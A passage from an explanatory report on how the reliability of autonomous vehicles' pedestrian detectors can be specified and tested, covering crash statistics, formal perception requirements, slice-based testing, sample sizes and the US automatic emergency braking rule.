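Crashes that injure pedestrians are rare, which adds to the uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark predicts 40 such crashes and a fleet has 3, an observed reduction of 92.5%. A fleet that averages anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance could plausibly have 3 by chance, so the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 78% to 98%. The fleet is clearly safer than the benchmark, but it might have three times as many crashes in the next period without having become any worse.

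The human drivers in the comparison also include those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The comparison is reasonable for judging whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, but it doesn't show that they do better than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo made that narrower comparison for Santa Monica.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. In 2023, about 7,300 pedestrians died on American roads and vehicles covered roughly 3.2 trillion miles, which is about one death per 440 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 0.45 pedestrian deaths in 200 million miles, roughly the distance that Waymo reported in 2026, and would have a 64% chance of none. A fleet would need about 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the national average. City streets have more pedestrians than the average American road, so a comparison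 limited to cities might require fewer miles.

Minor collisions are more common but harder to compare. About 43% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo believes it is currently impossible to estimate with high certainty how often human drivers have collisions this minor. This is one reason to compare injuries instead of all collisions.

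### What a crash rate reveals about perception

A low rate of pedestrian injuries is good evidence that the whole car works well on the streets where it drives. If Waymo's detectors often missed people right in front of the car, its injury rate could hardly be so low. But the rate depends on speed, planning, braking and the behaviour of everyone else on the road, as well as on perception.

The crash rate in Waymo's comparisons can give the wrong idea of how well the detector works. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, so the Santa Monica collision would count against the car even though, by Waymo's account, the detector picked up the pedestrian immediately. It also leaves out cases where the detector missed a pedestrian completely but the person was on the pavement or jumped out of the way.

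Most failures to detect a pedestrian probably never lead to a crash. Suppose a car passes 50 pedestrians per mile and completely fails to detect one in a million, and that one in a thousand of those undetected is in its path and can't get away. The car then fails to detect someone every 20,000 miles but hits someone only every 20 million. If a software update doubled the number of detection failures, the fleet would hit someone every 10 million miles. It might have to drive tens of millions of miles before the increase was clear in its injury statistics, even though the detection failures would have doubled from the first day.

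The Cruise recall shows how rare a serious fault can be. If the fault recurs once every 10 million miles, a fleet has about a 39% chance of encountering it in 5 million miles. If it recurs once every 100 million miles, the chance is only about 5%. Cruise might easily have driven for years longer without discovering that its software could make a car drag someone.

Uber's earlier crashes gave even less warning that its software would lose track of a woman pushing a bicycle. In the 18 months before the death in Tempe, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, according to the NTSB. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two, a pedestrian damaged a test car that had stopped. In the other two, the test car hit a bent bollard and a parked car, and the operator had taken over steering before it hit the parked car.

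An overall rate can also hide poor performance for a small group. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs or mobility scooters, and a car is ten times as likely to injure them as anyone else, total injuries are only 9% higher than if everyone faced the same lower risk. In the earlier illustration, where chance alone could put the average anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8 crashes, nobody would notice a 9% difference. Sorting the injuries by group would help only after enough people in each group had been hurt.

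## How can reliability be required and tested without a complete description?

Crash statistics may take tens of millions of miles of driving to show that a fleet's detector has got worse, so engineers need a way to judge it sooner. Nobody can list every way a pedestrian may look, but a partial specification can limit what counts as a correct answer. The nine-foot height rule is a small example. More ambitious ones set limits on range and delay, compare the detector with people, check its output for consistency over time, or state what its training data must contain.

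### Working back from a pedestrian crossing

Czarnecki and Salay propose starting from the risk of a crash. Engineers list what the car must determine about a pedestrian, such as position, pose and activity, and the conditions that may make this hard, such as poor light, occlusion and unusual clothing. For each driving situation, they then set the distance at which the detector must work, how long it may take and how uncertain its output may be.

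Czarnecki and Salay give no figures, but Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, work through a case. A car is approaching a British crossing in daylight, and it must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derive requirements for the detector:

- At 50 m from the crossing, it must identify the pedestrians who are on the crossing or within a metre of it.
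- It must not miss any pedestrian in more than one frame in five.
- It must place each pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position.

The 50 m that Gauerhof and colleagues allow is based on comfortable braking. A car that starts at 60 km/h and slows by 20 km/h every second stops in 25 m. The other 25 m gives the car 1.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and decide to brake.

None of these requirements describes a pedestrian, so engineers can check them as easily for a man in a poncho as for a man in a suit, if they have a recording of a man in a poncho 50 m away. A further requirement is much harder to check, because performance must be the same in every situation within the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and light for which the car is designed.

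### What the training data must contain

Gauerhof and colleagues also trace the hazard back to the training images. If the detector has to find people 50 m away, for example, the images must include people at that distance. They compared their data requirements with JAAD, a public set of street videos.

| Required of the data | What JAAD contains |
|---|---|
| People at distances up to 50 m and beyond | Mostly people very close to the car |
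| A sufficient range of pedestrians | Children and a man with a pushchair, but nobody running, carrying an umbrella or wearing a waterproof jacket, and no disabled people |
| A sufficient range of weather and light | Rain and snow, but no fog or sunset |
| Boxes at most 10% larger than the person in any dimension | No account of how anyone checked the boxes |

A list like this lets engineers notice a gap before the detector misses someone. But the word "sufficient" doesn't specify how many umbrellas are enough, and a detector may still miss people with umbrellas after training on hundreds of them.

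ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, makes this kind of work part of the car industry's safety process and builds on the standards for faults and for functional insufficiencies. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data sets as carefully as its software, argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking the component after the car is on sale. The document gives general guidance for AI in road vehicles and sets no maximum miss rate for pedestrians.

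### If a person can see it

People can usually recognise a car in a slightly dark or blurred photograph, so it seems reasonable to expect the same of software. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this idea into a requirement that a computer can check. They measured the visible change in an image as

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

where VIF is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 for a perfect copy and falls towards 0 as the image loses visible information. If a change is invisible or improves the image, $\Delta_v$ is 0. They then found out how much change people tolerate:

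1. Software altered photographs in eight ways, such as changing the brightness, blurring them or adding frost, each by varying amounts.
2. About 2,000 people looked at the images for 0.2 seconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". Five people judged each image.
3. For each kind of alteration, the researchers found the value of $\Delta_v$ at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost it was 0.84.

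Within that range, the software's accuracy on the altered images must be at least as high as on the originals. The researchers call this correctness-preservation. A second requirement, prediction-preservation, is that the software must keep its original answer, right or wrong, about as often as it does when the image has barely changed. This check doesn't require labeled test images.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. On small, low-resolution pictures, the alterations lowered the classifiers' accuracy by between 0.8 and 8 percentage points. On larger photographs, accuracy fell by about half a point at most, and the failures there reflect the test as much as the classifiers. For example, ResNet50 lost 0.45 points when the researchers added noise, with a standard error of 0.61 points. To pass with a standard error that large,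 it would have had to score a full point higher on the noisy images than on the originals. It was already right on 99.5% of the originals, so it could have gained at most half a point.

A poor classifier can also pass, because the requirement compares its accuracy only with its own accuracy on unaltered images. In one of the paper's illustrations, ResNet50 classifies one image in three correctly both before and after a change in brightness, which satisfies correctness-preservation. The requirement therefore needs to be combined with a minimum accuracy.

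Applying the rule to pedestrians would take new experiments, because the limits depend on the kind of image. For frost, the limit fell from 0.84 on the larger photographs to 0.61 on the small ones. Also, none of the eight alterations changes a person's pose or puts an object, such as a van, in front of them.

The human standard works worst in the dark. As an image gets darker, people eventually stop recognising what is in it, and the requirement no longer applies. A detector could miss every pedestrian beyond that point and still comply, although most fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark. A driver might well fail to see a pedestrian in a dark coat at 80 m on an unlit road, so the rule wouldn't require a car to detect that pedestrian, even if its lidar or thermal camera could. The limits may be too lenient by day as well, because an attentive driver looks for longer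 than 0.2 seconds.

Human vision is a reasonable minimum but a poor target. Under a requirement based on stopping distance, the car must either detect people in time to stop or drive more slowly, regardless of what a human could see.

### Rules over time

The Uber car in Tempe kept changing its label for the woman it hit. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, introduce a formal language for forbidding such changes, called Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic. Their first example is that a new object must get a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears. If $c_k(i)$ is the class of object $k$ in frame $i$, the second half of the rule is

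$$c_k(i) = c_k(j)$$

for any two frames $i$ and $j$ in which the object appears after getting its class. In a short sequence from the KITTI driving data, a detector labelled someone a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third, which breaks the rule. Engineers could relax it by requiring the right class in only four frames out of five.

The language can also express rules about space. For example, every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point, and an object must not jump to a different place between frames. Software can check these rules on unlabelled recordings. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also used such rules to find inconsistent labels in public driving data.

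But consistent output can still be wrong. A detector satisfies the rule about labels if it calls a pedestrian a vehicle the whole time, or if it never detects her. Some trackers also start a new track when the label changes. The software then treats the old object as gone and the new one as having had only one label, so it finds no violation. Engineers could add a rule that a tracked pedestrian must not disappear while in plain view. Such a rule might have flagged the lost track in the Cruise crash.

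### Scoring the hard cases separately

A detector with an acceptable average miss rate can still do very badly in some conditions, so testers divide their data into slices by condition and score each slice separately. Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector on JAAD, and its log-average miss rate was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. The table divides these pedestrians by height and occlusion.

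| Height in image | Not hidden | 25–75% hidden | Over 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 46.8% | 54.1% | 62.2% |
| 75–100 pixels | 20.2% | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| 100–200 pixels | 8.0% | 16.1% | 25.7% |
| 200–400 pixels | 7.5% | 13.2% | 19.1% |
| 400–600 pixels | 10.8% | 21.2% | 31.0% |

Engineers call a condition that systematically makes a detector worse a performance-limiting factor. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) lists distance, occlusion, crowding and visibility as examples. Occlusion qualifies here because the miss rate rises with it in every row.

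Other factors are harder to isolate. In scenes with snow on the ground, the miss rate for the smallest unoccluded pedestrians was 39.3%, lower than the 46.8% for all scenes. Snow might make dark clothes stand out, but the images came from only five places, so the snowy streets may have been easier for other reasons. To identify a limiting factor, testers need scenes that differ in that factor and little else.

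### Fifteen thousand combinations

Conditions also occur together. Suppose testers choose six factors with five levels each:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Posture | Standing, walking, running, crouching, lying |
| Clothing | Dark, pale, patterned, bulky, reflective |
| Light | Noon, low sun, dusk, street lamps, headlamps only |
| Share hidden | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80% |
| Distance | 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 m |
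| Car's speed | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 km/h |

These give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. Testing every pair of levels from different factors takes only 25 tests, because each test covers 15 pairs. If the levels of each factor are numbered from 0 to 4, there is one test for each combination of posture $a$ and clothing $b$, and the other four factors are set to the remainders when $a+b$, $a+2b$, $a+3b$ and $a+4b$ are divided by 5. Every level of each factor then meets every level of every other factor exactly once. Fewer than 25 tests can't be enough, since posture and clothing alone form 25 pairs.

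In this plan, the person crouching in dark clothes ($a = 3$, $b = 0$) appears under street lamps, 60% hidden, 60 m from a car travelling at 40 km/h. The plan also tests a crouching person lit only by headlamps and a person in dark clothes lit only by headlamps, but never a crouching person in dark clothes lit only by headlamps. A detector that fails only on that combination would pass all 25 tests. The tests cover every pair of levels but only a fifth of the combinations of three levels.

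### Choosing which images to inspect

Testers rarely have time to examine every image closely. Hüger, who works at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, proposes a way to choose, called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage or RISC:

1. A language model suggests dangerous conditions, and engineers keep those that simple software can recognise. Hüger kept six.
2. Each condition gets a weight. The weight is higher if a miss would be more serious, if the condition is common or hard for the detector, or if good average results might make people overconfident. People close to or overlapping vehicles got 0.23, night 0.19, small or distant people 0.15, glare 0.11, crowds 0.08 and blur 0.05.
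3. Software tags each image and adds up the weights. A crowd of distant people beside a car scores 0.46.
4. Testers inspect the highest-scoring images, and their report must state which conditions had too few images to support a conclusion.

Hüger tried this on 1,000 street images and selected 200. Of these, 98.5% contained a missed pedestrian and at least one of the six conditions, compared with 34% of 200 images chosen at random.

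This comparison overstates the method's advantage. Misses counted only in images that showed at least one of the six conditions, and 634 of the 1,000 images showed none. A random selection could therefore score only about 37% on average, even if the detector missed someone in all the remaining 366. The detector also missed 95.5% of pedestrians in the random set and 87.3% in the selected one, so almost any image with people in it would have contained a miss.

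A more serious flaw in the tags is that the software used the detector under test to find crowds, small pedestrians and people near vehicles. If the detector found nobody in an image, the image got none of those tags, so a complete failure could end up at the bottom of the list. Hüger warns that the tags may share the detector's failures. A separate detector or a lidar could provide more independent tags.

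The report on gaps may be the most useful part of RISC. Only two of the 1,000 images counted as night scenes and three as glare. The selection included both night images but no glare images, because the glare images scored 0.11 and the many images of small pedestrians scored at least 0.15. Two images are too few to show how the detector performs in the dark, however high the weight for night, and the protocol requires testers to state this beside the score. Hüger suggests adding a quota for each condition, which would help with glare but not with the shortage of night images.

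### How many encounters are enough?

Suppose a car maker wants to show that its detector completely misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of $n$ independent encounters without a miss would be $0.9999^n$. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

So the test needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. If the detector misses one person, the number rises to about 47,400. Showing the same reliability for each of the 25 combinations in the plan above would take 750,000 encounters, and showing it for all 15,625 combinations would take about 470 million.

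The encounters also have to be independent. A camera that takes 20 images a second records 30,000 images in 25 minutes, but if the same few people appear in most of them, the images count as only a few encounters.

Treating successive images as independent can make a detector look far safer than it is. Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of pedestrians per image, and each pedestrian appears in ten images over half a second.

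| How the misses arise | Pedestrians missed in all ten images |
|---|---|
| At random in every image | $0.2^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 million |
| 1% of pedestrians missed every time, the rest at random | About 1 in 100 |
| 20% of pedestrians missed every time, the rest never | 1 in 5 |

A score per image can't distinguish these detectors. Random misses hardly matter, because a tracker can bridge them. But if a detector misses someone because of a dark coat or a crouching posture, the cause is usually still there in the next image. Gauerhof and colleagues' limit of one missed frame in five helps because it applies to each pedestrian. The third detector would exceed it for a fifth of all pedestrians, although its average is exactly one in five. The researchers had no software to check this requirement, so they left the check for later work.

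### Which pedestrians matter most?

Missing someone 100 m away on the pavement is usually less dangerous than missing someone just ahead in the road. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, in *From Evaluation to Verification*, used distance as a simple measure of danger. They tested software that labels every pixel on 1,196 simulated pedestrians, 2 to 120 m from the car. For each person, they calculated the overlap between the pixels labelled "pedestrian" and the correct ones. Their score is the greatest distance within which nobody falls below a chosen overlap $\delta$:

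$$d_\delta = \max\{d : \text{everyone within } d \text{ has an overlap of at least } \delta\}$$

The distance was 54 m with a required overlap of 0.15 and 33 m with 0.5, so the software would meet the 50 m requirement for the British crossing only under the more lenient standard. A small overlap might be enough to make the car brake but not to place the pedestrian within 50 cm.

If the software had missed one person at 12 m, this score would have dropped to 12 m, however many others it had found, whereas an average might have barely changed. But how convincing the score is depends on how many people were tested. If the pedestrians were evenly spread, about 310 stood within 33 m, and software with a miss rate of almost 1% could still find all 310. The test was also limited to daylight scenes in the same simulated town that supplied the training images.

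Distance alone can be a poor measure of which pedestrian is most urgent. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, with a woman standing in its lane 40 m ahead and a man walking along the pavement 10 m ahead. Distance ranks the man first, although the car will pass him and reach the woman in 2.9 seconds. Time to collision, which is distance divided by closing speed, ranks the woman first but leaves out the man, who could still step into the road. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a further group of measures, based on where road users could go.

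Combining measures avoids some of these problems. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) weights each pedestrian by both time to collision and distance, and gives time more influence because it accounts for movement. Training with these weights penalizes the network more for errors about the people most at risk. *EPSM* (2025) also accounts for how severe the collision would be. All such weights depend on predicting what people will do, so a man who suddenly turns into the road may have had a low weight a moment earlier.

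### The American braking test

Regulators can test what the car does instead of specifying how it must perceive. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and other light vehicles in the United States. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires the brakes to respond to pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, and the car must not touch the pedestrian dummy in any track test. The rule doesn't prescribe which sensors the car uses or when it brakes. Two further tests check that the car doesn't brake without reason.

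The *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* from the test-equipment supplier 4activeSystems lists tests with an adult or child crossing from the left or right and with a pedestrian standing in the car's path. In one crossing test, two parked cars hide the pedestrian dummy at first. The parked cars are 1 m apart and at least 1.15 m to the side of the approaching car's path, and the dummy crosses 1 m beyond them. Stopping in this test doesn't show that the car would stop for a child who emerges closer to its path.

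Car makers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass if, for example, it succeeded in five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, pointed out that the moment of braking had varied by at least 0.15 seconds in NHTSA's own research. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 m in that time. NHTSA replied that car makers must allow for such variation in their designs. But passing even a strict track test is weak evidence about rare failures. If a car completes 50 runs without contact, its true failure rate under those conditions could still be almost 6%.

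The rule isn't yet binding on car makers, and the deadline may move. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing it from September 2029 to September 2031 for major manufacturers, with 60 days for public comment. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the proposal, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the extension sound final. NHTSA's stated reason was that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, noting that the original rule gave the industry more than five years and that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. But a car can have automatic braking and still fail the rule's tests.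 Two years earlier, NHTSA had defended the 2029 date as practicable, partly because one moderately priced car had already met the requirements.

The dummies leave out most of the variation that makes pedestrians hard to detect. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, define an adult and a child dummy that imitate a person's appearance and radar echo, but neither definition mentions body heat. Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* describes tests with heated dummies, in which only a system with a thermal camera passed every night test. FLIR sells thermal cameras, but the other cars' poor night results agree with NHTSA's.

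A car could pass with these two dummies and still miss someone in a wheelchair, a kneeling worker or a woman under an umbrella. Tests also need a dummy that behaves the same way every time, whereas a real person's radar echo changes with every step. NHTSA acknowledges that real traffic varies in ways such a standard can't test efficiently. The tests set a useful minimum, as long as car makers don't design only for the dummies.

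### Conditions that nobody listed

If nobody thinks of a condition, testers won't make a slice for it or build a dummy to represent it. Better lists of conditions reduce this problem but can't remove it. Czarnecki and Salay accept that developers can discover some situations only through extensive driving. There are several ways to limit the harm in the meantime.

Monitoring cars in use can reveal unlisted conditions. Suppose one pedestrian in ten million wears a certain kind of costume. A fleet that drives a million miles a week and passes 50 pedestrians per mile will meet about five people in that costume each week. Software could flag recordings in which a track vanishes or a lidar detects something that the camera detector misses, and engineers could then add the costume to the tests. But if every sensor's software misses the person and no incident follows, the recording may not be flagged.

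The car can also estimate how uncertain its perception is. Czarnecki and Salay describe an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then reconstructs it. After training on the detector's own training images, it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the detector may be unreliable. This could work for thick fog that the training images lacked, but it is less likely to work for one unusual pedestrian. A person 35 pixels tall and 10 wide fills less than 0.02% of an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so even a completely wrong reconstruction would barely change the total error. Low confidence in a reported box is also a useful warning, but the detector gives no such warning about a person it misses entirely, because it reports no box.

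Operators can keep a car out of conditions in which nobody has tested it well. Gauerhof and colleagues limit their car to British roads in daylight, and outside those limits it must stop safely or hand over to a driver. This works for darkness, snow and unfamiliar roads, provided the car notices when conditions change. NHTSA doubts that Tesla's software does so in glare. The approach works much less well for variation in pedestrians, because an operator can't keep people in unfamiliar costumes off the roads where its cars drive.

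Driving more slowly helps no matter why a detection is late. With the same delay and braking as for the child behind the van, a car doing 30 km/h stops in time if it first detects a pedestrian 10 m ahead, but a car doing 50 km/h hits them at about 41 km/h. If the car never detects the pedestrian, it hits them at either speed, but at 30 km/h instead of 50 if it was driving more slowly.
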